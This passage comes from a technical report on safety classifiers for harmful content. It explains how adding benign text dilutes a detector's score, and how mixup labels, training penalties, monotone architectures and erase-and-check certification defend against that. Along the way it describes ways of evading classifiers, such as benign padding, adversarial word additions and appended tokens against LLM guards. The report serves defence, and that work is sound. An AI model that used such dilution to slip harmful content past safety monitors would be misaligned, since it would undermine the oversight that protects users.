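| Replaced version plus the same twenty paragraphs | Pass | Flag (wrong) | Pass | Pass |

The word detector gets four of the six verdicts right and the other two detectors get five each, but all three have a consistency of zero on this set. The errors also show what is wrong with each detector. Removing the gas instructions is the weakest test, because it removes the suspicious words along with the harm and makes the text shorter. Replacing the instructions with a harmless paragraph of the same length and subject avoids both problems.

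The last row checks for false alarms, which become more likely as a text gets longer. Adding paragraphs changes both the length and the harmful share, so the set could include a version that repeats the gas instructions to reach the same length, like the control in *LongGuard*. The correct verdict for that version is still "flag".

The added paragraphs have to be unrelated to the harmful part, because related text, such as a sentence condemning a quoted slur, can change the correct verdict. Whether it does depends on the policy, so the experimenter has to choose a policy and label every version before running the detector. If two parts are harmful only in combination, like the rooftop photo and its caption, replacing either with a neutral one should change the verdict to "pass".

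Larger sets are harder to get completely right. A detector that judges each version correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would have a consistency of 90% on pairs but only 74% on sets of six. Consistency scores are therefore comparable only between sets of the same size. A separate error rate for each kind of edit is more useful for finding where the detector fails.

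## Training on mixtures of harmful and benign examples

Researchers who include mixed inputs in a detector's training data have to choose a label for each mixture. Mixup, the best-known way of mixing training examples, averages the examples' labels in proportion to how much of each example is in the mixture. That works well for many tasks, but it can teach a detector to ignore small amounts of harm.

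### Mixup and CutMix

Mixup takes two random training examples, with inputs x₁ and x₂ and labels y₁ and y₂, and draws a ratio λ (lambda) between 0 and 1. It blends the inputs and the labels in that ratio:

x = λ·x₁ + (1 − λ)·x₂

y = λ·y₁ + (1 − λ)·y₂

Suppose x₁ is a harmful photo with the label 1, x₂ is a harmless photo with the label 0, and λ, the weight on the harmful photo, is 0.1. A pixel with a brightness of 200 in the harmful photo and 40 in the harmless one has a brightness of 56 in the blended photo, which gets the label 0.1. λ usually comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution. If α = 1, every λ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, while a smaller α makes most blends look almost like one of the two originals.

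*A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) explains that mixup encourages a model's output to change linearly as one example is blended into another. Mixup also gives the model new blends throughout training, which makes memorising the original examples less useful. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) describes such methods as widely adopted, partly because they transfer easily to new kinds of data.

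CutMix copies a rectangular patch from one image, pastes it over the same region of another, and mixes the two images' labels in proportion to area. An 80 × 50 patch covers 10% of a 200 × 200 image, so pasting a harmful patch of that size onto a harmless photo gives the label 0.1.

In a mixup blend with λ = 0.1, the harmful photo is faint, so a low label seems reasonable. CutMix pastes its patch at full opacity, so if the patch contains a readable threat, the new image contains the whole threat but still gets the label 0.1.

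### Mixing text

Words cannot be averaged directly, so *Augmenting Data with Mixup for Sentence Classification* (Guo, Mao and Zhang, 2019) averages the numbers that represent them. The first method pads the shorter sentence with zeros, then blends the two sentences' word embeddings (the list of numbers for each word) position by position. The second method turns each sentence into a single vector, then blends the two vectors.

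With one type of network, the first method raised accuracy on film reviews from 75.5% to 78.0%. But on another set of reviews, both methods lowered accuracy from 80.4% to about 77.5% when the word embeddings were random and fixed during training.

In *Mixup-Transformer*, Sun, Xia and colleagues (2020) blended BERT's final hidden states, always in equal parts and only in the second half of training. This improved 14 of 16 results on standard language tasks, by about one point on average. The largest gain, from 68.2% to 71.8%, was ten more correct answers on a 277-question test. The researchers left blending whole paragraphs or documents to future work.

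Other methods splice pieces of text together. *TreeMix* (2022) recombines grammatical phrases from different sentences, and warns that the mixed sentences can have confused grammar and several meanings. BERT did worse on all ten tasks when trained only on these mixtures than when trained on the original sentences, so the method trains on both.

None of these tests was about detecting harm, and there is little evidence on mixup for that purpose. *A Comprehensive Study on NLP Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (Jahan, Oussalah and colleagues, 2024) describes mixup but doesn't include it among the five methods it compares. It does show that small edits can easily make a label wrong, since using BERT to replace words in a text changed the correct label more than 6% of the time.

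### What a fractional label teaches

Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a label y and a score p is

−y·ln(p) − (1 − y)·ln(1 − p).

The loss is lowest when the score p equals the label y, so a model that fits its labels gives an input labelled 0.1 a score of 0.1, and the input passes at a threshold of 0.5. A score of 0.9 would raise the loss from 0.33 to 2.08. Under the any-harm rule, the same input is labelled 1, so a score of 0.1 has a loss of 2.30 and a score of 0.9 has a loss of only 0.11.

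Here are the two labels for some spliced texts, assuming that all paragraphs are the same length:

| Training text | Fractional label | Any-harm label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 harmless paragraphs | 0 | 0 |
| 18 harmless and 2 harmful | 0.1 | 1 |
| The same, plus 20 harmless | 0.05 | 1 |
| 16 harmless and 4 harmful | 0.2 | 1 |

Fractional labels teach a detector to score a text by its harmful share, so they encourage monotonicity under substitution but not under addition. Any-harm labels are consistent with both kinds of monotonicity. They don't teach the detector to score four harmful paragraphs higher than two, but neither kind requires that.

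Multiplying a perfect fractional score by the number of paragraphs would still give the number of harmful paragraphs, which is 2 for both the second and third texts. But real scores have errors, and this multiplies the errors too. A 400-paragraph text with one harmful paragraph should score 0.0025, so an error of 0.01 would change the estimated count by four.

Blending whole-text vectors can have the same effect on a detector as splicing texts. Some detectors average the hidden states of all tokens before computing a score. If the surrounding text doesn't affect those states, the average for a text that is one-tenth harmful is 0.1 times the harmful part's average plus 0.9 times the benign part's average. Mixup with λ = 0.1 produces this vector and trains the detector to score it 0.1, so the detector learns to score a text lower when more of it is benign.

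Fractional labels can also express uncertainty. Bayer, Kaufhold and Reuter (2021), in *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification*, note that some edits keep the correct label only with a certain probability, and that the label can reflect that probability if it is known. A label of 0.1 would then mean a 10% chance that the text is harmful, not that a tenth of it is harmful. The flat guide, for example, certainly contains gas instructions, though they make up only 5% of it.

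If harmful passages appear inside long Wikipedia articles but harmless passages appear alone, a detector trained on any-harm labels can learn that long texts or encyclopaedic sentences are harmful. The remedy is to put harmless passages into the same surroundings, much as in a contrast set.

Splicing also makes harmful examples more common. If 10% of the original examples are harmful and each new text combines two random ones, 19% of the new texts are harmful under the any-harm rule. With ten pieces per text, 65% are. Fractional labels would still average 0.1. Harmful texts may therefore be far more common in training than in use, and a detector trained on the any-harm labels may flag too much unless somebody rebalances the data or resets the threshold.

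### When the label of a blend is wrong

Even outside harm detection, blending examples of two classes can produce what is really an example of a third. Suppose a classifier sorts paint samples into red, purple and blue. An equal blend of red and blue pixels is purple, but mixup labels it half red and half blue. *GenLabel* (2022) calls this manifold intrusion, and also argues that mixup's standard labels are not the best for accuracy.

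*GenLabel* keeps the blend but changes its label. It fits a statistical model to each class's examples and uses these models to estimate which class or classes the blend belongs to. The purple sample would then get a label close to "purple". AdaMixup, an earlier method by Guo's group, instead learns which mixing ratios make blends less likely to collide with real examples.

A two-class detector can have a similar problem. If two harmless texts are harmful only in combination, like a description of a house and a question about its quietest entrance, both rules still label the spliced text 0. Splicing a condemning sentence onto a slur can cause the opposite error, since many policies would allow the combined post. Random pairing will rarely produce either case. *GenLabel*'s approach could correct such labels only if the original data showed which combinations are harmful.

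A more common problem is that the original examples can themselves be mixed. The flat guide is labeled "harmful", but its first ten paragraphs are harmless. Splicing those ten onto ten harmless paragraphs from elsewhere produces a harmless text with a fractional label of 0.5 and an any-harm label of 1, when both should be 0. CutMix has the same weakness, since a patch from a harmful photo may show only the sky.

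Mixing examples that have the same label can still produce wrong labels. Jahan and colleagues describe a method that swaps halves between two tweets of the same sentiment. If one harmful tweet has its insult in the first half and another has it in the second, a swap can produce one tweet with both insults and one with neither, and both keep the label "harmful". The safest approach is to insert a complete passage known to be harmful on its own.

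### Training on how the parts relate

A detector can also learn directly from the relation between the parts and the whole. Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Multi2AV-Safety*, did this for requests to systems that generate video with sound. Each request combines two or more inputs, which can be text, images, audio or video. The researchers' detector, PerceptGuard, scores each input separately during training and then scores the whole request. Besides the usual loss for wrong labels, it pays a penalty if the scores don't fit together:

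| Harm in the request | Penalty |
| --- | --- |
| Exactly one part is harmful | max(0, harmful part's score − whole score − 0.05) |
| Only the combination is harmful | max(0, highest part score + 0.2 − whole score) |
| Everything is harmless | max(0, whole score − highest part score − 0.05) |

Suppose a violent video gets a harm score of 0.9 alone but only 0.6 with a harmless caption and soundtrack. The penalty is 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.25, and it falls to zero once the whole request scores at least 0.85. This is monotonicity under addition with a tolerance of 0.05. Training holds the video's own score fixed when reducing the penalty, so the detector can't lower the penalty by rating the video as safer.

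The penalties don't replace ordinary labels. If two harmless parts each score 0.02 and their harmful combination scores 0.22, the second penalty is zero, but the request still passes at a threshold of 0.5. The first penalty also does little if the detector already gives the harmful part a low score.

Jiang and colleagues compared two detectors, one trained with the penalties and one without. Both were trained on labels for the parts and the whole. On 4,550 openly harmful requests with at least one harmful part and one benign part, the penalties raised unsafe recall from 68.0% to 72.6%, so the detector caught 209 more requests. Recall rose by 5.4 points for requests with two parts, but by only 1.5 points for those with three and 1.1 for those with four, for which recall was already higher.

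Part of the gain may come from flagging more inputs, both harmful and benign. On 14,000 responses to requests with images, the penalties cut misses from 1,335 to 719 but raised false alarms from 3,132 to 4,404. F1 also fell from 83.5 to 74.7 on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous. But flagging more inputs probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because average F1 over 24 sets of requests rose from 87.4 to 88.6.

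The full version of PerceptGuard also trained on written explanations and on labels for the type of attack. It wrongly flagged 8.5% of 550 harmless combinations, compared with 10.2% and 24.0% for two other detectors that accept all four kinds of input. But it wrongly flagged 42.5% of 428 harmless image-text pairs in which one part could look unsafe alone, compared with 56.1% for the next-best detector.

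Jiang and colleagues also ran a direct test of dilution. They kept one harmful part fixed in each of 100 requests and added benign parts one at a time:

| Detector | Flagged with 1 benign part | With 2 | With 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Omni | 79 | 70 | 60 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni | 73 | 59 | 56 |
| PerceptGuard | 76 | 89 | 79 |

PerceptGuard avoided the steady decline of the other two, but adding benign parts can still lower its harm score. It missed at least ten requests with three benign parts that it had flagged with two. A training penalty discourages such drops, but preventing them entirely requires a constraint built into the model.

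### Detectors trained on long mixed inputs

Few published detectors have been trained on harmful passages inside long benign texts. Chen and colleagues write that guardrail models are trained almost exclusively on short text, and their study of dilution did not include retraining.

The clearest evidence comes from Kramár and colleagues, whose attention probe for cyberattack requests missed most attacks in long prompts until they added long prompts to its training. Here is what else changed:

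| Error | Trained on short prompts | Long prompts added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long attacks missed | 87.9% | 1.3% |
| Short attacks missed | 10.0% | 9.4% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 35.9% | 29.3% |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Short harmless prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Short harmless security questions flagged | 10.1% | 7.0% |

The gain in detecting long attacks is very large, but even a small false-positive rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. If one long prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a false-positive rate of 1.2% means about twelve false alarms for every attack caught. The long test prompts were all requests placed in source code, so the results may not apply to other kinds of text, such as a forum thread or a household guide.

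Training on long prompts also cost 22 times as much, because the prompts ran to as many as a million tokens and their hidden states didn't fit in the chips' memory. On this task, probes with better rules for combining token scores did nearly as well when trained only on short prompts. The weighted average of all errors was 2.4% for the probe trained on long prompts and between 2.5% and 2.6% for the three best probes trained only on short ones.

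*AprielGuard* (2025) describes a detector that ServiceNow trained on about 328,000 synthetic examples of up to 32,000 tokens. The company tested it on its own set of AI agent records, which were also up to 32,000 tokens long. The detector caught 77% of unsafe records and wrongly flagged 2% of safe ones, while the strict version of Qwen3Guard caught 25% with the same false-positive rate. It is unclear from this comparison how much the long examples helped, because AprielGuard was also trained on agent records.

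Labelling each chunk of a long training text separately avoids the choice between a fractional label and an any-harm label for the whole text. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) trained its probes this way, using a language model to label the chunks. It excluded unlabelled chunks from both the training loss and the evaluation. If the language model tended to leave the hardest chunks unlabelled, the probes would look more accurate than they are.

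## Detectors whose score cannot fall when benign material is added

The penalties in PerceptGuard's training made its score less likely to fall when benign parts were added to a request, but it still fell sometimes. Other detectors are built so that their score cannot fall in this way. Most of the evidence about them comes from malware detection, where benign additions have been a problem for decades. However, this design limits what the score can measure. For example, it cannot measure what share of the input is harmful.

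### Why the harmful share can't be the score

If a detector's score depends only on the harmful share of a text and is monotone under both addition and substitution, then the score is the same at every share above zero.

One version of the flat guide has 2 harmful paragraphs in 20, a share of 10%. Adding twenty benign paragraphs cuts the share to 5% and can't lower the score, so f(5%) ≥ f(10%). The original guide has 1 harmful paragraph in 20, a share of 5%. Replacing one of its benign paragraphs with a harmful one raises the share to 10% and can't lower the score either, so f(10%) ≥ f(5%). The two scores must therefore be equal.

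The argument works for any two shares above zero. Call the smaller one a = p/q and the larger one b = r/t, where p, q, r and t are whole numbers.

- Start with a text of pt parts, of which pr are harmful, so the share is r/t = b. Add benign parts until there are rq parts in total, and the share is p/q = a. Addition therefore requires f(a) ≥ f(b).
- Start with a text of qt parts, of which pt are harmful, so the share is a. Replace benign parts with harmful ones until rq are harmful, and the share is b. Substitution therefore requires f(b) ≥ f(a).

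Only a text with no harmful parts can score lower than a text that has some. The score has at most two values and can indicate only whether the text contains any harm, which is the any-harm rule.

The proof needs substitution only for texts that are harmful throughout, because adding paragraphs to a mixed text can't make it wholly harmful. Addition is enough for two mixed texts, since adding harmful paragraphs raises the harmful share and adding benign ones lowers it.

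A monotone score can still take many values if it depends on something other than the share of the input that is harmful, such as the number of harmful paragraphs or the severity of the worst one.

### Three ways to build a monotone detector

A malicious program still works after someone adds benign code that never runs. Malware detectors often describe a program by a list of features, such as the libraries it imports and the files it opens, so the extra code adds features without removing any.

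The simplest monotone detector gives each feature a weight of zero or more, adds up the weights of the features that are present, and flags the program if the total reaches a threshold. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) explain in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* that training pushes the weights of benign features to zero, so these features influence where the threshold is set but have no effect on the verdict for any particular program.

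For example, an ordinary detector of harmful texts might give "chlorine" a weight of 3 and "radiator", "landlord" and "deposit" a weight of −1 each, with a threshold of 2. If a text contains only "chlorine", it scores 3 and the detector flags it. Adding the other three words lowers the score to 0, and the text passes. If negative weights aren't allowed, those three words get a weight of zero and the score stays at 3.

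A neural network's score cannot fall when an input rises if every layer has non-negative weights and an activation function that never decreases. A rise in any input then either raises each value in the next layer or leaves it unchanged, and the same holds at every later layer up to the score. Training can keep the weights non-negative by resetting any negative weight to zero after each step.

Decision trees can also be monotone. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about a program's features and then gives a score, and a boosted model adds up the scores of many trees. To make each tree monotone, the training software limits the scores on the two sides of every question so that adding a feature to a program never lowers its score.

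The third method converts each feature into several numbers, called channels, and keeps the highest value in each channel across all features. A final layer adds these values using non-negative weights. The step that converts features to channels needs no constraint because it processes each feature separately, so a new feature can't change the channels of an old one.

Constraining only the final layer doesn't work if the detector adds up the features' contributions first. Suppose a malicious feature contributes 2 to a channel, each benign feature contributes −1, and the final layer multiplies the result by 1:

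| How the channel combines features | Malicious feature alone | With two benign features added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 2 | 0 |
| Maximum | 2 | 2 |
| Sum, with negative contributions set to zero | 2 | 2 |

In the first row, the evidence is lost before the final layer. Taking the maximum isn't enough either if the final layer can have negative weights. Added benign features can't lower any channel, but they can lower the score by raising a channel with a negative weight.

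### The price in missed malware

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, trained boosted trees on more than a million Windows programs. They first checked, for each category of features, which way a malware author could easily change them. They kept imported libraries because an author can easily add one but can't easily remove one that the malware uses. They dropped features that are easy to change in both directions, such as the internet addresses a program contacts, leaving about half of the 200,000 features.

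Incer and colleagues tested the detector as a company would use it, training it on scans from before a certain date and testing it on the next 40,000 scans. Averaged over five dates, an ordinary detector caught 74.6% of malware with a false-positive rate of 0.9%, and the monotone one caught 61.9% with a rate of 1.0%. The gap in detection averaged about 13 points and ranged from 8 to 20 points across the dates.

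Some of that difference may come from losing information rather than from the constraint, because the ordinary detector used all 200,000 features and the monotone one used only half of them.

Incer and colleagues recovered most of the loss by running both detectors and flagging a program if either one did. In one combination, the monotone detector alone caught 56% of malware and the pair caught 73%, with a false-positive rate of about 1%. Adding benign material can't hide the 56% from the monotone detector, but it could still hide the other 17%.

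Microsoft added monotone classifiers to its antivirus software in late 2018. The software runs them alongside ordinary classifiers and combines the results. The monotone classifiers catch less malware overall, but one of them protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else had caught.

The two systems treat digital signatures differently because they make different assumptions about whether malware writers can get them. Incer and colleagues reasoned that they couldn't, so they counted the absence of a trusted company's signature as suspicious. Microsoft's monotone models ignore signatures because the attackers behind several malware families did get trusted certificates, sometimes by impersonating real businesses. If an attacker can add a signature, a detector that lowers its score for signed files isn't monotone under addition.

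### Is there any other way?

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) proves that, in a certain sense, a detector must be monotone to resist benign additions.

Here, a detector is robust if no change from a given list of possible changes to a program can turn a "malicious" verdict into a "benign" one. One direction of the proof is straightforward. If the changes can only raise feature values, and the classifier's score never falls when a feature value rises, then none of the changes can lower the score, so the detector is robust.

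Conversely, any robust detector can be rewritten as a step that converts the original features into new ones, followed by a monotone classifier. The new features come from ordering programs by the score the detector already gives them.

The proof has a small gap because it assumes that a robust detector's score never falls, while the definition only requires that a flagged program stays flagged. With a threshold of 0.5, a score could fall from 0.9 to 0.7 and still meet the definition. The result still holds for the verdict. If "malicious" counts as 1 and "benign" as 0, a robust detector is one whose verdict never goes from 1 to 0, so the verdict can serve as the single new feature.

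Put this way, the result nearly restates the definition, and it doesn't help anyone find good features. But it does establish that a detector whose "harmful" verdicts stay the same after every benign addition has a monotone verdict, however it works internally.

A monotone classifier's score can still fall if adding benign material lowers its input features, so the hard part is choosing the features. Gimenez and colleagues warn against histograms, which record what proportion of a file each byte value makes up. Adding other bytes lowers that proportion, just as adding benign paragraphs lowers the harmful share of a document. In their tests, a monotone neural network that used a standard feature set including histograms resisted 71.5% of attempts to change its verdict, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network.

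With 40 features hand-picked to be hard to lower, the monotone network resisted every attempt to evade it. The ordinary network did too on the same features, though without a guarantee. But the monotone network scored a randomly chosen malicious program above a randomly chosen benign one only 69.0% of the time, compared with 89.9% for the ordinary network. Since both networks used the same inputs, most of the 21-point loss probably comes from the monotonicity constraint.

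Their own system, ERDALT, learns suitable features from examples of altered programs. Swapping one Windows function for an equivalent one, for example, can lower the count of the first function but not the combined count of both. ERDALT resisted 96.0% of attempts and ranked a malicious program above a benign one 93.0% of the time. It can only guard against the kinds of changes in its training examples.

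### MalSets

The most complete test of a monotone detector is in Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro's *More Is Never Less* (November 2026). They built MalSets, which takes the maximum in each channel and then applies a final layer with non-negative weights, and tested it on 224,965 Android apps from Google's app store. About a tenth of the apps were malware, defined as apps that at least two antivirus products had flagged.

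MalSets treats an app as a set of strings, such as the permissions it requests and the web addresses it contains. The median app has 199 strings. A general-purpose text encoder turns each string into a list of 3,072 numbers, and a small network reduces those to 200 channels. In multiple-instance learning terms, the app is the bag and the strings are its instances.

Earlier detectors for the same kind of data used a fixed list of strings, for example 10,000, and ignored all others. This seriously limits a monotone detector, which can't lower its score for benign evidence and so depends on finding as much malicious evidence as possible. In this dataset, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had never appeared in the training year, but the text encoder can still process them.

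The researchers trained each detector on apps from 2021 and tested it on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Every month, they also trained it on 400 new, correctly labeled apps, mostly those for which its predictions were least certain.

To test the effect of additions, they took the malware that each detector had caught and added up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps. The strongest version of the test used full knowledge of the detector and chose the pieces that lowered its score the most. These are the results, with F1 measured on unaltered apps:

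| Strings used | Pooling | Non-negative weights | F1 | Caught malware missed after additions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | Sum | None | 37.5 | 100% |
| 10,000 | Sum | Last layer only | 17.5 | 100% |
| 10,000 | Sum | All layers | 13.1 | 0% |
| 10,000 | Maximum | None | 45.7 | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | Maximum | Last layer only | 36.9 | 0% |
| All | Sum | None | 37.8 | 100% |
| All | Sum | Last layer only | 36.3 | 0% |
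| All | Maximum | None | 48.1 | 96.5% |
| All (MalSets) | Maximum | Last layer only | 38.4 | 0% |

The second row shows the failure in the worked example. Constraining the last layer of an ordinary network more than halved its F1 and gave no protection. The same constraint worked in the seventh row, even though that network sums contributions, because it sets negative ones to zero first.

The maximum alone gave almost no protection against the strongest additions, but it improved F1 on unaltered apps. That gain helped offset the F1 lost to the constraint, and MalSets scored slightly higher than the ordinary, unprotected network in the first row.

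MalSets still had an F1 9.7 points below that of the unconstrained version, a loss of about 20%. Herzog and colleagues write that it has the smallest relative loss, but this is true only compared with older designs, which lost between 23% and 65%. Their own versions with a maximum and 10,000 strings lost less, at 18% and 19%.

Whether the constraint is worthwhile depends on how often people add benign code. On unaltered apps, the unconstrained version scored 9.7 points higher. In the study's closest test of ordinary dilution, the researchers added benign code at random, with no knowledge of the detector. The unconstrained version then missed 46.9% of the malware it had caught before, and its F1 dropped to 29.2, 9.2 points below MalSets.

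Retraining can also help an unconstrained detector. When the altered apps were among those labeled each month, the unconstrained version learned from them and then missed only 24.5% of the malware it had previously caught. Its F1 was 36.7 or 30.3, depending on the extent of the additions, while MalSets stayed at 38.4.

The guarantee covers only additions, so someone who removes or rewrites malicious code can still lower MalSets' score. The study also used only one dataset, and the task was hard for every detector in it, with F1 scores below 50.

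Herzog and colleagues also measured a limit that applies to any monotone detector. If a benign app contains every feature of a malicious app, it must score at least as high, so the detector can't classify both correctly. This affected 32% of the malware when the detector used 10,000 strings and 3% when it used all of them. With more detailed features, one app is less likely to contain every feature of another.

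### Monotone detectors for text

The oldest monotone text detectors are spam filters. Fleshman and colleagues trained one on two public email collections, representing each email by which of the 10,000 most common words it contained. The filter's weights were all non-negative, so adding words to an email couldn't lower its score. Adding seven well-chosen benign words to every spam email made an ordinary filter miss all the spam in the first collection, and four words were enough in the second.

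The monotone constraint lowered the filter's accuracy on unaltered email from 96.5% to 82.6% on the first collection and from 99.7% to 93.6% on the second. Fleshman and colleagues suggest running an ordinary model most of the time and switching to the constrained one when there are signs of tampering.

A list of words misses much of what makes a text harmful, but a language model isn't monotone, because new tokens take attention away from old ones. In *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) constrained only the layers between the attention layers of T5, a small model, to be monotone. They left attention unconstrained so that a word like "not" could still reverse the meaning of a sentence. They don't claim that the whole model is monotone, and they tested it on summarising, so the work doesn't provide a monotone harm detector.

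A guarantee can also come from running an ordinary detector many times. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure called erase-and-check. To guard against up to 20 tokens added to the end of a prompt, it removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20, and runs a detector on every version. It flags the prompt if the detector flags any version. If the detector flags a harmful prompt alone, the procedure will also flag that prompt with up to 20 tokens added to the end, because one of the versions is the harmful prompt alone.

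With Llama 2 as the detector, the guarantee covered 92% of harmful prompts, and the procedure passed 97% of harmless ones. Llama 2 missed the other 8% of harmful prompts even when nothing was added to them.

The number of checks grows quickly if the additions can go anywhere. For a 120-token prompt that includes 20 added tokens, the procedure needs 21 checks if the additions are at the end, about 2,400 if they form one block anywhere, and more than 10²² if they can be scattered. Erasing tokens one at a time isn't practical for the flat guide because it has nineteen benign paragraphs around one harmful one.

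Chunked detection is related to this method, since it erases everything except one piece at a time, but it takes less computation. If each piece is a paragraph, adding paragraphs cannot change the verdict from harmful to benign. This guarantee fails if the pieces are fixed blocks of 256 words, because ten new words at the top of the text move every boundary by ten words, and a boundary may then cut the gas instructions in half.

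MalSets' design could be applied to paragraphs. An encoder would process each paragraph separately, and a final layer with non-negative weights would score the maximum of each channel across paragraphs. Unlike the any-harm rule, such a detector could flag a text whose paragraphs are harmful only in combination. For example, one paragraph might raise a channel for dangerous chemicals and another a channel for a neighbour's ventilation, and the two together could cross the threshold. The detector would still be monotonic, because a text could score higher than its individual paragraphs but never lower than any of them. Nobody seems to have published a test of this design on harmful text.

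### Reading from left to right

In most current language models, each token gets information only from earlier ones, so a detector that scores every token won't change its earlier scores when somebody adds text at the end. The new text can only add scores, so the highest score never falls. This gives only half of the guarantee, because text added before the harmful part can still lower that part's scores.

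Suppose the flat guide's score reaches 0.9 at the end of the gas instructions and gradually falls to 0.2 by the last paragraph. At a threshold of 0.5, a detector that uses only the last token's score misses the guide, while one that uses the running maximum flags it and would still flag it if more paragraphs about radiators were added.

If the hundred paragraphs come first, there is no such guarantee, and the score at the gas instructions might peak at 0.4 instead of 0.9.

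Starting again at every paragraph would fix this. The detector would process the guide from paragraph 1 to the end, then from paragraph 2 to the end, and so on, and keep the highest score from any run. Whole paragraphs added before or after the guide then couldn't lower the result, because all the original runs would still be there. For a twenty-paragraph guide, the detector would process 210 paragraphs instead of 20. Paragraphs inserted in the middle could still lower the score if they interrupt the run that produced the highest score.

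If a detector processes only the last 8,000 tokens of a text, a long enough addition at the end pushes the gas instructions out of its input. Fleshman and colleagues found another exception in a malware detector that padded short files to a fixed length. The detector had learned to treat the padding as slightly suspicious. Adding benign code replaced some of the padding, and 0.6% of malicious files evaded detection despite the non-negative weights.

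Systems that stop an assistant's answer at the first alarm already use the running maximum. The system in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) scores the unfinished answer only at a few checkpoints, so the user may have read some harmful text before the alarm.

The running maximum can be useless with a detector that wasn't trained for it. Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, using line-by-line logs of what programs do. Given complete logs, an ordinary detector separated malware from benign programs almost perfectly. When they used its highest score over all the partial logs instead, a malicious program outscored a benign one only 51% of the time, which is close to chance. The detector had learned to rely on signs that a program was benign, and many benign programs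 looked malicious until those signs appeared.

The monotone detectors ranked a malicious program above a benign one about 99% of the time, whether scored on the complete log or by the running maximum. These are the same for a monotone detector because its score is always highest at the end. The comparison for the ordinary detector used only 1,000 logs, but the gap is far too large to be chance.

A text detector that will use the running maximum of its scores should be trained on that maximum, or something close to it. Otherwise, the opening of a harmless crime story may trigger it before the text is recognizable as a story.

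### When context should lower the score

If adding text can never lower a detector's score, added context can't clear a post that the detector would otherwise flag. The post about the man on the bus, for example, quotes a slur to condemn it. A platform might want to keep that post but remove one that contains only the slur. The slur alone would then have to score at or above the threshold, and the longer post below it. But the longer post is the slur plus added text, so its score can't be lower, and a monotone detector gets at least one of the two posts wrong at every threshold.

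More training doesn't help, because if the training data has equally many examples of both posts, labelled 1 and 0, the loss is lowest when the detector scores both 0.5. Herzog and colleagues measured the same limit in apps, where a benign app contained everything in a malicious one. Such cases became rare in malware once the features were detailed enough, but they won't become rare in text about hate speech, because quoting a slur means including it.

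The damage this does depends on where the detector runs. If 90 of every 100 posts containing a slur are abusive, flagging all of them wrongly flags 10. On a forum where people report abuse they have suffered, most of the flags could be wrong.

One reply is to narrow the guarantee. The definition Gimenez and colleagues use starts from a list of possible changes, which doesn't have to include every addition. It could be limited to adding unrelated text, which shouldn't affect the verdict under almost any policy. For example, a detector could score each paragraph together with the ones before and after it, then take the highest score. A condemnation next to a slur could then lower the score, but unrelated paragraphs added far from the slur couldn't.

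Distance is a crude test of relevance. The title of the breast cancer post applied to all eight photographs, and a title can be far from a paragraph that it makes acceptable. A model could select the relevant context instead, but the guarantee would then depend on how accurately it did so.

Narrower guarantees seem to reduce accuracy less. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, trained a detector of malicious PDF files to withstand limited changes, such as benign material inserted in one branch of the file's structure. During training, they calculated the lowest score that any such change could give a malicious file and adjusted the detector to bring that score back above the threshold for detection. The detector was 99.74% accurate, with a false-positive rate of 0.56%, compared with less than 0.1% for the best ordinary detectors. On average, the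 guarantee held for about 92% of the malicious files they tested.

A detector can also limit how far context lowers a score. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) includes a similar limit for features that are easy to change. Suppose a detector flags any text with a logit above 0, and context can subtract at most 2. A slur with a logit of 1.5 could drop to −0.5 in a post that condemns it, and the post would pass. Instructions for making poison gas with a logit of 4 would stay at 2 or above in any context. This works if the material that context can excuse also tends to score lower, but the worst slurs score high even though context can excuse them.

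The other main reply is to use two detectors. A monotone detector flags passages, and a holistic judge then evaluates each flagged passage in context and makes the decision. Suppose the detector flags 95% of harmful texts and 10% of benign ones, and the judge confirms 90% of the harmful flags and 10% of the benign ones. Together they catch 85.5% of harmful texts and wrongly flag 1% of benign ones.

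In the combination that Incer and colleagues tested, either detector could flag a program, so adding benign material could not undo a flag from the monotone detector. Here the monotone detector and the judge both have to flag the passage. Benign text can't lower the monotone detector's score, but it could still sway the judge. The guarantee is therefore only that adding benign text won't stop a passage the monotone detector would flag from reaching the judge.

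This still helps, because the detectors in *LongGuard* caught far more harmful passages when the surrounding text was hidden. A judge that gets the gas paragraph, clearly marked, with a few paragraphs of context has much less text in which to miss the harm than one that gets the whole guide.

A company can choose differently for each kind of harm. In a detector like Iris Content Guard, which scores each category separately, only some of the scores would need to be monotone. For weapons instructions, a monotone score would wrongly block little beyond the occasional handout for gas-safety inspectors, which a person could approve on appeal. For hate speech, where the same words can be abuse or be quoted as evidence of it, a judge that can lower the score still has to make the final decision.

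## How AI assistants respond to partly harmful requests

An assistant can do just the acceptable part of a request, but what counts as acceptable depends on where the harm is. Sometimes a user combines a harmful request with a benign one, for example by asking how to bleed a radiator and how to get poisonous gas into the flat next door. The two answers are independent, so the assistant can answer the first question and decline the second.

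In other cases, the user makes a single request for a benign task on harmful material, such as translating the flat guide. The assistant could translate nineteen paragraphs and say that it left out the eleventh, but people disagree about whether translating that paragraph would be wrong.

### Harmless tasks on harmful text

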